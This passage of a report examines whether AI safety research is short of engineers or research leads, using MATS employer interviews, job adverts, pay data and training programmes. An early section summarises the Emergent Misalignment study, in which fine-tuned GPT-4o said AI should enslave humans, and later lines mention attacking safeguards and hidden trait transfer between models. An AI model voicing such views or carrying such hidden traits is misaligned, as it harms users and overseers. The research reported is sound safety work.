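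Research on how models behave can take even fewer resources. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further. They used 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not mentioning them. The new model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of open-ended questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

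Betley and colleagues could run this experiment without a cluster or a large codebase because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads a file of examples and gets access to a modified model. The researchers still had to prepare the examples, send the model questions and have another model grade the answers, but short scripts can do all of this.

It was harder to work out what the result meant. To test whether any extra training on code would have the same effect, Betley and colleagues trained one comparison model on secure code. They trained another on the insecure code, but rewrote the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. Neither model became broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter. Betley and colleagues left a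 full explanation as an open problem.

Another excellent engineer would have added little to the main experiment. It depended on someone noticing a strange result, taking it seriously and thinking of the right comparisons. But looking for the cause inside GPT-4o would have required OpenAI's permission, and probably tools like Anthropic's.

### Reusing other people's engineering

The fine-tuning experiment took Betley and colleagues little work because OpenAI's engineers had already built the system that ran it. Other shared tools save work in the same way. TransformerLens, a free software library, lets researchers record and alter the activations of many openly available models with a few lines of code, much as Jones's software did for Claude. Inspect, which the UK government's AI Security Institute released in 2024, handles the routine parts of testing a model, such as sending it tasks,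 scoring the answers and keeping logs. Anthropic's researchers have also shared a later method, circuit tracing, which anyone can try with a public notebook and a website called Neuronpedia, according to the Latent Space episode *The Utility of Interpretability*.

Such tools can change which people are scarce. In the hypothetical lab from earlier, three leads had room for twelve engineers. If good tools meant each lead needed only two, the lab would have room for six and would be short of leads sooner. But someone has to build the tools and adapt them to new models. An engineer who does this well may help dozens of teams, so that one post could be very valuable even if few of those teams are short of engineers.

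Shared tools rarely cover the largest models completely. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an attempt to train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire needed activations for 3 billion tokens, which would have taken about a year to collect at 100 tokens a second.

Goodfire started from SGLang, free software that runs large models efficiently. SGLang gets some of its speed by joining texts from different requests and cutting long ones into pieces, which makes it hard to tell which activation belongs to which word. It also couldn't save activations in the way Goodfire needed. Goodfire's engineers modified a copy to save the activations without delaying the model and to record where each one came from. Their version processed 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight chips, so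 ten such machines could finish the job in about six hours.

SGLang handled most of the work of running the model, but Goodfire's team had to understand its internals to add the rest. They also had to know what the research required. It needed the model only to read text, so they left out support for an optimisation that mainly speeds up writing. Goodfire ends its account by inviting job applications, so it had the same reason as Anthropic to stress how hard the engineering was. But the changes it describes are specific, and a researcher who knew only how to use SGLang could not have made them.

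Tools do only part of the work, whatever the scale of the project. A researcher using Inspect still has to design the tasks and check that a low score reflects, for instance, dishonesty rather than confusion. A customer of a fine-tuning service can train only the models the company offers, in the ways it allows, and usually cannot see their activations.

### Where the claim holds

Engineers are most plausibly the bottleneck in research on very large models, particularly in a company's internal codebase, once a method has worked on a small scale and needs new infrastructure to go further. Jones was describing this kind of work. The claim is much weaker for experiments on small models or through a hosted service, where researchers can mostly use existing tools.

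A few well-known projects cannot show how much of the field falls into each group. *Scaling Monosemanticity* and *Emergent Misalignment* are well known because they succeeded. Failed projects usually leave no paper, whether they failed for lack of an engineer or because nobody thought of a good comparison. Even for the successes, the record is incomplete. Anthropic's statement of contributions for *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists tasks but not hours, so readers cannot tell how much of the work went on infrastructure or how much sooner the project would have finished with another engineer. Better evidence would come from following every project that a range of teams began in a given year, including the ones they abandoned, and recording what delayed each one.

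## What employers told interviewers in 2024 and 2025

MATS interviewed employers in two rounds, with 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024 and 23 at the end of 2025. Interviews like these can cover more teams than the record of a few famous projects, but neither round was designed to test Jones's claim about engineers. The first began as a check on the rival claim that the field was mainly short of people to lead research.

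### The case for research leads

Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two directors, made that claim in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), a memo meant to start a discussion. He wanted the field to pursue many more lines of research in parallel, partly because powerful AI might arrive soon and partly because different approaches are less likely to fail for the same reason. He thought the main obstacle was a lack of good people to lead research. Redwood Research had shrunk partly because it could not hire or train enough research managers. Few new organisations had appeared, despite enormous interest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older non-profit, had long frozen its hiring, but it immediately took on five more people when one researcher joined.

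Kidd thought engineers were much easier to find. Bootcamps such as MLAB and ARENA could grow, and other groups could copy them, because they needed machine-learning tutors, who were plentiful, rather than scarce alignment researchers. Engineers also cost less than scientists. And the people who carry out a project don't have to share its aims as fully as the person leading it, so employers have more candidates to choose from.

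Kidd and Jones probably had different engineers in mind, since no bootcamp can supply the years of experience with large codebases that Jones wanted. Kidd also saw engineers as a constraint, calling contributors a "serial bottleneck" and leads a "parallel" one. He presumably meant that more engineers would finish each project sooner, while more leads would allow more projects at once. On that reading, both could be right, and the choice between engineers and leads depends on whether the field needs to finish projects faster or pursue a wider variety of them.

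Like Jones, Kidd had a stake in the answer. The memo argues that the best way to develop research leads is to give them good mentors and a cohort of fellow researchers, both of which MATS offers.

A 2023 survey gives neither side much support. Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote to 54 AI safety experts and received 19 replies. Asked which groups the field should try harder to reach, respondents ranked information-security experts first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. Software engineers were not among the leading groups. Respondents who did technical work ranked the doctoral students level with the security experts. When asked what technical safety needed, some respondents mentioned senior researchers and "executors".

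However, the question was about outreach, and respondents were told to allow for how hard each group was to reach. An expert could want more outreach to security specialists without having a job for one. One reader asked whether the organisations expected to hire, say, ten security experts or just wanted somebody else to fund the work. Justen and colleagues also warned that their sample was small and made up of experts the centre's staff already knew.

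### Three kinds of researcher

For its 2024 study, MATS interviewed 31 people for between half an hour and two hours each. They were senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists and policy experts. MATS promised them anonymity and published what it called a distilled consensus, without attributing views to any person or employer. Anonymity makes it easier for a manager to admit that a team is struggling, but readers can't tell how many interviewees held a particular view, or whether several of them worked at the same lab.

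The study's three archetypes were Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers. Connectors open new lines of research, and the study's examples include Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. Most Connectors can design and run experiments, but they choose them based on a theory they have worked out themselves. They often take a long time to produce anything useful because they first have to absorb and debate many other people's ideas.

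The main example of an Iterator is Ethan Perez, who has contributed to a wide range of empirical projects. A good Iterator makes a prediction, tests it, learns from the result and has the next experiment ready as soon as the computers are free. Beginners may work on a problem simply because someone told them it was useful. With experience they become choosier about problems, and some develop excellent research taste.

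Amplifiers could be useful researchers but are better at managing and communicating. Kidd later told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that the closest equivalent in the technology industry is a technical program manager, who organises and understands engineers' work but may not write much code. He considers himself one, having earned a doctorate in physics but found research less sociable than he wanted.

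MATS acknowledged that these categories are loose, and experienced people often fit more than one. They also leave out part of what "research lead" usually means, since a Connector with a brilliant idea may have no talent for running a team, and an Amplifier who runs a team very well may be working on someone else's idea.

### What each kind of employer wanted

Priorities varied with the size and type of organisation:

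| Employer | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Safety teams at the frontier labs had a long backlog of experiments, as well as questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. They most wanted experienced Iterators with a strong background in machine learning, who could plan and run a series of tests with little help.

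Nearly every role at these labs also required a very high standard of software development. Interviewees warned that many developers would be overwhelmed by a codebase the size of Anthropic's, DeepMind's or OpenAI's. The labs also set a high bar because almost everything they do relies on code written in-house, and good code is easier to build on later.

This supports Jones's account of the skill labs needed, but not his ranking of engineers above researchers. If a lab expects excellent software skills from everyone, it won't hire researchers who lack them, but engineers who have them must still meet its other requirements.

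Small organisations ranked Iterators above machine-learning engineers. Because the study treats the two as separate kinds of hire, this ranking is its most direct evidence against the view that engineers were the main shortage. Small organisations probably preferred Iterators because a team of six needs people who don't wait for instructions, and has no giant codebase to keep a specialist busy. Still, engineers came second, ahead of managers and people with new ideas. Small organisations were also generally short of money, so many could not have hired everyone they wanted.

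Organisations started to need Amplifiers badly as they approached 20 staff, because until then the founders could usually manage everyone themselves. About 18 months after the report, Kidd told Haimes that Amplifiers were the "dominant hiring need" for organisations with 10 to 30 staff, and nearly as sought after as Iterators at larger ones. He said that the field had no good way of training them and that relatively few MATS alumni had gone into such roles.

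### How far an Iterator is an engineer

Whether the demand for Iterators counts as demand for engineers depends on how much the two roles overlap. Replying to the member of Anthropic's interpretability team who had defended research engineers, one of the people behind the MATS study said research engineering was largely an Iterator role with different technical requirements. They added that someone with a software background could prepare for it by running experiments that required building many of their own tools. They also said that some MATS fellows, including those who tested models for dangerous behaviour, might make strong research engineers "down the line", which suggests that most were not yet ready for the role.

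Kidd told Haimes that an Iterator has strong research taste but uses it within an established approach, and that an engineer who just carries out tasks is not an Iterator. He gave his own doctorate in quantum physics as an example. He took existing theories, came up with new hypotheses and found new ways to test them, without trying to invent a new kind of physics.

Haimes told Kidd that a friend had complained the field was training paralegals when it needed lawyers. Haimes had also worked with one or two MATS alumni who were technically very good but could not frame a hypothesis, test it and analyse the results as rigorously as he wanted. Kidd replied that the comparison was unfair to Iterators. Applicants to work with Neel Nanda, for example, must devise their own research questions in a test that takes about ten hours. Kidd conceded that MATS sometimes picks the wrong people, and said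 that choosing well matters more than anything the programme teaches.

Kidd was describing an experienced Iterator. The 2024 report used the word more broadly, and according to it, even inexperienced Iterators could help a team with a lot of experiments to run. A novice who has just finished a coding course might count as an Iterator in the report but have much less experience than Kidd had in mind. The employers' answers were closer to Kidd's description, since the labs asked for experience and the small organisations wanted at least some.

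MATS's suggestions for spotting Iterators caused another disagreement. MATS advised that if two candidates got the same score on a standard coding test, the one who finished faster was the stronger Iterator. A reader objected that such tests reward speed, while senior engineers aim for code that other people can read and maintain, which often takes longer to write. MATS largely agreed and said it did not want to rely too heavily on the tests. An employer who relied on them could hire a very quick experimenter and turn away an engineer who would keep a large codebase in order.

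Research engineers and Iterators both write code and run experiments, so the roles overlap heavily. But an engineer can be excellent at moving data between machines without having much research judgement, and an Iterator who works on small models may never need to understand a cluster. Employers who asked for Iterators wanted people who could code well, and most also wanted research judgement.

### Fifty Iterators and ten managers

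When MATS asked interviewees how many of each kind they wanted, many gave answers like "50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors". Someone who read only these numbers would conclude that the field should prioritise training Iterators, and MATS decided to weight its own intake towards them.

But the numbers reflect how teams are built. MATS estimates that one manager makes room for five to ten Iterators, so a lab that wanted ten new safety teams would need 10 to 20 Amplifiers and 50 to 100 Iterators, even if Amplifiers were much harder to find.

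Suppose the lab that asked for 50 Iterators and ten Amplifiers can find only 30 Iterators and four Amplifiers. If each Amplifier can manage five people, the four Amplifiers can use 20 Iterators, and the other ten have no manager. One more Amplifier would put five of them to work, while one more Iterator would add nothing. If each Amplifier can manage ten people, the four can use 40 Iterators, and the lab is short of Iterators instead. MATS's estimate covers both cases, so it doesn't show which kind of person is the bottleneck.

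MATS also estimated that one manager is worth 2.5 to 5 other employees, by crediting the manager with roughly half of what the team produces. This holds only if the organisation could not have hired the team without the manager and can hire them once the manager has arrived. The second condition depends on good applicants being available.

Another reader doubted that even a large number of Iterators would do much good, suggesting that if 100 people already worked on interpretability, they would have done most of the easy work. MATS replied that interviewees were pursuing many different lines of research, and that each could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators if not for a lack of managers and, to a lesser extent, money. This is strong evidence that there was useful work for Iterators to do, but it also means that management, not the supply of Iterators, limited how much of it got done.

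Many organisations promote managers from within, particularly once some of their researchers have been there for more than a year, so an Iterator hired one year may relieve the shortage of managers the next. This is a good reason to train more Iterators, though it works slowly and depends on people wanting to manage. MATS was not seeing enough technical staff move into management to meet the demand.

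### Was leadership the bottleneck?

MATS concluded that the claim about research leadership was "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". The claim applied mostly to medium-sized organisations that wanted more people to share leadership. Smaller organisations had usually formed around a founder's ideas or found senior advisers early, so they had plenty to work on.

Even the medium-sized organisations often cared more about social skills than about original ideas. Several wanted an Amplifier with strong research vision and taste, but had noticed that people with a lot of vision tended to be worse at compromise. They decided to look for good collaborators who knew something about AI safety, and to leave the vision to the existing leaders. Kidd's memo had described people who would "own" a theory of how their research reduces risk, whereas the leaders these employers lacked were mostly managers.

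To MATS's credit, the study only partly supported Kidd's leadership claim, even though he managed and edited it. MATS also reported findings that were awkward for it, including that its programme and similar ones attracted too many inexperienced would-be Connectors, whom few employers wanted. One interviewee, asked whether the organisation could use another person with big ideas, said there were already many "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good.

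A reader thought existing organisations were the wrong ones to ask about demand for Connectors, and compared it to asking a company about its need for chief executives. A company usually wants only one and already has one. A researcher with a new direction may do most good by starting a new organisation, and the study could not interview organisations that did not exist yet. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about the need for founders, because that depended on complicated questions about the whole field's strategy, and that it hoped to say more later.

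This reply accepts the main point, that low demand from employers shows that few jobs are open to Connectors, but not that the field has enough of them. A similar argument led MATS to rename the report. A critic complained that "talent needs" sounded like what it would take to solve AI safety, when MATS had only asked what employers and funders were looking for. MATS explained that it had meant jobs and grants, and changed the title to refer to safety teams.

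The same problem affects Kidd's best evidence against looking for more Connectors. He told Haimes that leading Connectors and the people running labs say they have more ideas than they can carry out and need people to work on them. Many of them run organisations that exist to pursue their own ideas, so they could be expected to want more help. Kidd acknowledged that other researchers think all the current ideas are bad, but he asked how they would recognise a good one, since their arguments seemed broad enough to rule out anything.

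Academics also wanted Iterators most, but they valued Connectors more than the labs and small organisations did. Funders of independent researchers had plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more of them to propose work in a few established directions.

### The shortage of supervisors in late 2025

The shortage of supervisors that John Teichman found in his interviews for MATS Research also affected whom employers would hire. An organisation whose senior researchers have no time to supervise more juniors avoids anyone who needs much mentoring. It looks for people who can choose their own questions and work alone from the start, so promising beginners do not get jobs.

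A bad hire is especially harmful to employers with so little time for supervision, so many of them relied most on their own experience of working with a candidate or on a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". Newcomers therefore benefit from working closely with someone employers know. An engineer with an excellent record at a company outside the field may find that hard to arrange.

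Some larger organisations were limited by internal headcount rules rather than by supervision. They had the capacity to grow, but could not hire another engineer or manager until someone approved the post.

Frontier labs' demand for engineering was partly hidden from outsiders, because the labs relied on their existing engineers to build safety features into commercial models. Teichman adds that this work takes skills people usually acquire over years in industry, and that nobody can study it outside a frontier lab. So when Rohin Shah said his team at Google DeepMind had come to need more software engineering, he may have been describing a real shortage that a bootcamp graduate had little chance of filling. Outsiders had a better chance in safety research, especially if they were experts in an area such as testing language models.

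The course provider BlueDot reached a similar conclusion about seniority. Its *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers struggled most to find people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about the risks of AI. One of the four profiles BlueDot drew up describes an ideal engineer, who has written high-quality code for a demanding employer and can make sound decisions about the design of complex systems. Even in a post without management duties, this engineer would build working systems from vague descriptions of what they should do.

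That is close to the engineer Jones described, so his claim had not simply gone out of date. But the other profiles were for leads in research, communications and policy, and BlueDot did not rank the profiles or count how many employers wanted each. It presented them as illustrations assembled from several organisations. Part of the shortage came from the jobs themselves, because the organisations had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the salaries of big technology companies.

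The 38 leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed were more encouraging about how much experience applicants needed. According to *Survey results* (2025), several said that talented people, or those with one to three years' experience in a relevant skill, could get jobs after a BlueDot course or a fellowship. They made an exception for technical AI research, where they said a short course was not enough. Leaders also recommended start-ups as a place to gain engineering experience. The survey covered policy and operations too, so these answers don't contradict what MATS heard about technical teams.

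The agreement between these sources is some evidence, but they share an interest because MATS and BlueDot both train people for the field. BlueDot identified a lack of background knowledge as the biggest barrier for capable people and then recommended its own free course. Teichman, who chose organisations according to MATS's understanding of the field, reported that fellowships were a crucial route into jobs. Both conclusions are plausible, but someone with no training programme to promote might have asked more about candidates who were hired without attending one.

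Kidd also told Haimes that mentorship was the main bottleneck in AI safety, yet about 275 people applied to mentor in one MATS summer programme, and MATS turned down roughly 80% of them. Kidd thought at least a hundred of the mentors MATS couldn't take were good enough. Both can be true, because someone who can supervise a fellow for three months may not be free to join an organisation and manage its junior staff for years. Still, the surplus of good applicants suggests that the field had more people able to mentor than employers' complaints implied, and that part of the problem was a lack of paid places for them and their students.

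### Did employers still want coding skills?

Technical training still mattered despite the shortage of senior people. When Teichman asked what candidates for technical jobs lacked, employers mentioned the kind of machine-learning content that bootcamps teach. They also wanted people who could find their way around a large production codebase, quickly understand existing systems and coordinate with other teams. Another skill was knowing how long a piece of code had to last, because a tool that colleagues will use for a year has to be tidier than a script for one afternoon's experiment.

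Most of these skills are hard to learn from exercises. Employers suggested that training programmes give fellows a shared computing cluster and a large codebase, where they would have to propose changes and fit their work around other people's. This would resemble Jones's pull-request test more than a course in which each student builds a small model alone.

In 2024, MATS had already written that universities, labs and bootcamps trained many potential Iterators but did not always give them both the research judgement and the coding speed that the best jobs required. It said that someone recruited from outside AI safety might need six months or more of further training. MATS also suggested ARENA to would-be Amplifiers who wanted to learn about the field, so a coding course could be useful even to people who would never work as engineers.

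According to Teichman, research taste was perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to develop. Employers found that the usual three-month fellowship was often too short to show whether a fellow could work independently or just worked well under close supervision. Some wanted longer trials for that reason. Others wanted trials of only four weeks, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

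### What employers expected

In 2024, MATS's interviewees disagreed about what the field would need, but by the end of 2025 their views were closer. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. This fits the forecast by most of the technical organisations that Connectors would become more valuable within two years.

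Their reasoning came from changes they had already seen. Some teams at frontier labs told Teichman that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years and they were moving towards AI agents that build whole features by themselves. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors. The seniors noticed when the AI had designed something badly and told it what to fix, whereas juniors tended to accept its code, which somebody later had to rewrite. These were managers' impressions, not measurements of how well coding agents perform.

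If the managers were right, automation reduces the need for junior engineers before it reduces the need for senior ones. Jones's claim about great engineers would then be more defensible than the advice to beginners that grew out of it. The shift would also create a problem for the employers, because any that stopped hiring juniors would depend on others to train their future senior engineers.

David Africa, a researcher, went further in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026). He argued that technical execution was no longer the main bottleneck, because AI was rapidly automating it. The hard part, he wrote, was turning a vague worry about AI into a precise, answerable question and deciding which questions mattered. AI could suggest such questions, but people still had to judge whether they captured the worry, and he did not expect this to change within 18 months. He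 concluded that funders should stop paying for more capacity to implement ideas.

Africa was making an argument about research, not reporting what employers had told him, and his claim was stronger than theirs. The employers expected to need fewer people for execution in a few years, but in late 2025 they were still hiring Iterators and asking for better technical training.

There is little evidence on how well these employers forecast. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS Research replied that it had not specifically checked. Its impression was that the three archetypes were still useful but that the emphasis was shifting. Labs still wanted Iterators, while admitting that AI would largely replace their skills within a few years, and were starting to look for people with the strengths of both an Iterator and a Connector. The predictions in the 2024 interviews would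 have been hard to score anyway because they conflicted. The newer forecasts are easier to test, and MATS proposed checking them after two years, about when employers expected demand for Connectors to have risen.

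## What vacancies, applicant numbers and pay show

If research engineers were scarce, employers would leave posts open for a long time, raise pay, relax their requirements or find that few applicants could do the work. Each of these signs can have another cause. A lab may leave an advert up because it hires for the role all year, or raise pay because it has more money. Several signs together are better evidence, especially if they are stronger for engineers than for other staff.

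### Three years of job adverts

The best counts of vacancies come from the 80,000 Hours job board. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports that the board's monthly average rose from 63 AI-related jobs in 2023 to 105 in 2024. Jobs for people with one to nine years' experience grew most, and there were few for people with less. Employers most often wanted research skills. 80,000 Hours had also become better at finding jobs, which may account for some of the growth. The figures begin in 2023, so they miss the first year after Jones's post.

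*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Żurek, 2026) analyses the AI safety and security jobs that the board listed between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. The board tags each job with the main skills it needs, and a job can have several tags. There is no tag for research engineers, so the nearest equivalent is a job tagged with both research and software engineering.

| Employer | Jobs listed | Research | Research and software engineering |
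|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs | 645 | 37.1% | 17.2% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 54.4% | 20.9% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 440 | 46.6% | 9.8% |
| Universities | 229 | 85.6% | 10.0% |
| All employers on the board | 3,654 | 43.0% | 9.9% |

Demand for this combination came from a few places. The labs advertised 111 such jobs, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised 45, slightly more than the 43 from all 53 non-governmental organisations in the analysis.

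At the labs, however, the most common tag was information security, at 48.7% of jobs, ahead of software engineering at 39.2%. Żurek counted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek as labs. Anthropic posted 253 of the 645 jobs, but its figures were similar.

Security's share is high partly because of how 80,000 Hours chooses jobs. At frontier labs it lists only roles in safety, policy, security and similar areas, so it includes security staff but leaves out most other engineers. Some engineering jobs also lack an engineering tag. Anthropic's *Senior Software Security Engineer* is an engineering job that involves building login systems and securing cloud servers. But the Effective Altruism *Opportunities Board*, which takes most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and another career-advice group, tags it only as information security.

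Żurek's figures imply that 438 of the 645 lab jobs, about two-thirds, needed software engineering, information security or both. So labs were looking for many engineers, but a large share of them would protect the company's systems rather than run experiments. A course in training neural networks prepares people poorly for that work.

The analysis cannot show whether labs were shorter of research leads. Żurek examined 349 leadership posts separately and found that only 8.6% had the research tag and 2.9% the software-engineering tag. But she identified these posts by words such as "Chief", "Director" and "Head" in the title, a method that would include the director of a policy institute but miss a senior scientist who directs four engineers.

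### What four employers advertised in 2026

80,000 Hours lists 39 open safety, policy and security roles at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI. Anthropic's total has hardly changed since March 2026, when it was 38. Google DeepMind's has more than doubled from 12 in December 2025.

These totals don't separate engineers from other staff, but job adverts give some idea of the split. In a sample of 15 technical safety adverts from the three labs and AISI in 2026, ten had "engineer" in the title. Google DeepMind's three were all for research engineers, including *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind* (2026). AISI's five included *Research Engineer*, on the effects of AI on society, and *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*. Three of AISI's adverts, such as *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, and one of Anthropic's two were also open to scientists. OpenAI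 used "Researcher" in all five of its titles, including *Researcher, Alignment Science*, *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* and *Researcher, Pretraining Safety*. The sample is too small to show what proportion of each employer's vacancies were for engineers.

Job titles are also a poor guide to the work. In late 2025 OpenAI advertised its alignment post as *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Alignment*, but by 2026 the title was "Researcher, Alignment". For its *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* post, OpenAI wants "strong executors with excellent judgment" and accepts a background in research engineering. At Google DeepMind, a research engineer's duties include research into new alignment methods, according to *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026).

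Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that their Google DeepMind team thinks of the job as "member of technical staff", with some people leaning towards engineering and others towards science. Some roles depend more on engineering than on research experience, but researchers on the team also have to be fairly skilled engineers.

The traditional division between scientists and engineers is clearer in *Misuse Red Team*, an AI Security Institute advert for people to test AI models' safeguards by attacking them. Staff can still alternate between the two roles.

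The main requirements and pay in one advert from each employer, including Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), were:

| Employer and date | Experience | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Significant software, machine-learning or research engineering; some empirical AI research; some familiarity with safety research | $350,000–500,000 |
| Google DeepMind, August | Three years in software development, machine-learning engineering or research; work with research teams | $174,000–253,000, plus bonus and equity |
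| OpenAI, September | Strength in research engineering, machine-learning engineering or a similar field; no safety experience needed | $380,000–500,000, plus equity |
| AI Security Institute, September | Hands-on research with language models; publications at leading venues; clean research code | £65,000–145,000 |

AISI describes its list as examples of useful experience and is open to junior hires. Anthropic tells applicants they don't need every skill or a formal qualification. Still, someone whose only experience is a few weeks of coding exercises would struggle to meet any of these descriptions.

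Employers show little sign of having relaxed their requirements. Anthropic's 2024 advert, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, listed the same requirements as the June 2026 one, including some research experience. Jones had not mentioned research experience in 2021, although he was recruiting for the whole company rather than one research team. OpenAI is willing to take people with no background in safety, but it had already invited such people to join Superalignment in 2023. This gives it more experienced engineers to choose from but does little for beginners.

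Anthropic has advertised this job, continuously or on and off, for about two years. It could have hired dozens of people through the same advert, so the long listing doesn't show that the post is hard to fill. Slow recruitment also keeps vacancies open. Farquhar and Shah say their process usually takes at least a couple of months. A team that fills six posts a month through a two-month process will have about twelve open at any time, even if it always finds good people.

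### Pay

The bottom of the pay range for Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* job rose by a quarter in about two years, while the top fell. The range was $280,000–600,000 in 2024, $315,000–340,000 in January 2026 and $350,000–500,000 by June. Employers can widen or narrow a range without changing what they pay a typical recruit, so the rise at the bottom is only modest evidence of a shortage.

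Pay at Google DeepMind changed less. Its *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* post offered $174,000–252,000 in April 2026, almost exactly what the AGI safety post offered in August. These are base salaries, so they don't show whether the company had increased its share grants.

Comparing engineers with each other is more informative. The website Fast AI Jobs, which reposted Anthropic's June advert, gives a median of $300,000 for the 89 research-engineer salaries it had collected, and the alignment job starts above that. But Anthropic may pay all its engineers well. It also had about 400 vacancies, most of them outside the areas that 80,000 Hours lists. An engineer who can run experiments on a large model is useful to many of the teams outside those areas, so competition from them could raise safety salaries even if safety teams had plenty of applicants.

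Security engineering posts are common on the job board, but they don't seem to pay more than alignment engineering posts. Anthropic offered $320,000–405,000 for a senior software security engineer, less at both ends than for the alignment post. *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs* (2026), a senior Anthropic post in another kind of safety work, offered the highest range in the sample, $350,000–850,000.

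The widest pay gap is between the labs and government. Anthropic offered £250,000–270,000 for an alignment job in London, and even the bottom of that range is over 70% above AISI's highest salary. AISI already adds a technical allowance to base salaries, and at the top level this allowance is almost half of total pay. It seems AISI could not hire the people it wanted on base salary alone. Even if it still has trouble filling senior posts, London may have enough suitable engineers, employed by companies that pay them far more.

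### The queue to get in

Applicant numbers are easier to find for mentored research fellowships than for jobs. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* cites Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026. She also found that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, though she had not yet published the research behind that figure.

Some programmes are growing quickly. MATS began running three cohorts a year in 2026. At about 120 fellows per cohort, the size given in *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, it would train roughly 360 people a year.

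Over Żurek's three years, the 80,000 Hours board listed an average of about 520 jobs a year tagged as research, and about 120 tagged as both research and software engineering. At that rate, there would be four or five new fellowship graduates for every research job. The real ratio is probably lower, because the number of jobs has grown, one advert can lead to several hires, and some fellows go on to a doctorate or a second fellowship. Even so, these numbers are hard to reconcile with a general shortage of junior researchers. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* likewise concludes that, if Żurek is roughly right, the field is less likely to lack junior researchers than any other group.

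The acceptance rates understate applicants' chances of getting a place somewhere, because people apply to more than one programme. Someone who applied to ten programmes, with an independent 3% chance at each, would have about a 26% chance of getting at least one place. In practice the outcomes aren't independent, because strong candidates tend to get several offers and weak ones none.

### Why long queues and empty posts coexist

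Suppose five labs each have five vacancies, and the same 500 people apply to all five labs. Each lab receives 100 applications per post, which makes the jobs look very competitive. But only ten of the applicants have the necessary experience, so 15 of the 25 jobs stay empty. If a bootcamp also trained another 500 beginners who applied to every lab, each lab would receive 200 applications per post and 15 jobs would still be empty. Fifteen experienced engineers from other industries would fill them.

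This would explain why applicants say jobs are almost impossible to get while employers say they cannot find people. It also fits the adverts, which mostly ask for experience that a short course cannot provide. The labs could fill the empty posts with promising beginners, but senior researchers were already too busy to supervise more juniors.

According to Żurek, many fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for, despite having many applicants. She suspects that selection is part of the problem. A programme with thousands of applications can spend little time on each, and even good assessments predict performance only moderately well. Programmes may therefore be rejecting some of the talent that the field lacks.

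Qualified people may also choose not to apply. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours advised readers to take a safety job at a frontier company only if they had a "confident case" for its impact on safety, because it thought these companies were gambling with the future. An engineer who follows this advice may not apply to Anthropic or OpenAI, however well they pay.

### Jobs that never appear on a board

Job boards miss some of the demand for senior people. 80,000 Hours often hears from employers who would love to hire someone with many years or decades of experience but may never advertise a post. Żurek also expects her data to underrepresent senior and leadership positions, partly because organisations fill some of them in closed hiring rounds.

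Labs also move their own engineers into safety work and hire people through referrals, which affects vacancy counts for some jobs more than others. A lab that already employs hundreds of machine-learning engineers can transfer one to a safety team without advertising, but it may have to look outside for a specialist in network security. This could be another reason security is so prominent among the labs' listed jobs.

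Fellows can do research for a lab without filling an advertised job. In one project, Anthropic fellows studied how a model can pass on a trait, such as a preference for owls, to another model through apparently meaningless lists of numbers.

Vacancy counts leave out the jobs an organisation would create if it had someone to supervise them, and this is their most important omission. If the organisation looks for that supervisor through personal contacts, the job board will show no vacancies, even if there are many useful experiments to run.

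## What the training programmes taught, and why

If a belief that engineers were scarce shaped the training programmes, it should show in what they taught, whom they admitted and what their funders paid for. Most of the coding courses descend from MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, which Redwood Research ran in January 2022 and again that summer. Its main successor is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which began in early 2023 and scheduled its ninth run for October and November 2026.

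### MLAB week by week

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed MLAB with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of App Academy, which teaches programming in intensive full-time courses. Habryka and Shlegeris had announced about 20 places. About 500 people applied, Redwood added a few places, and 28 people took part.

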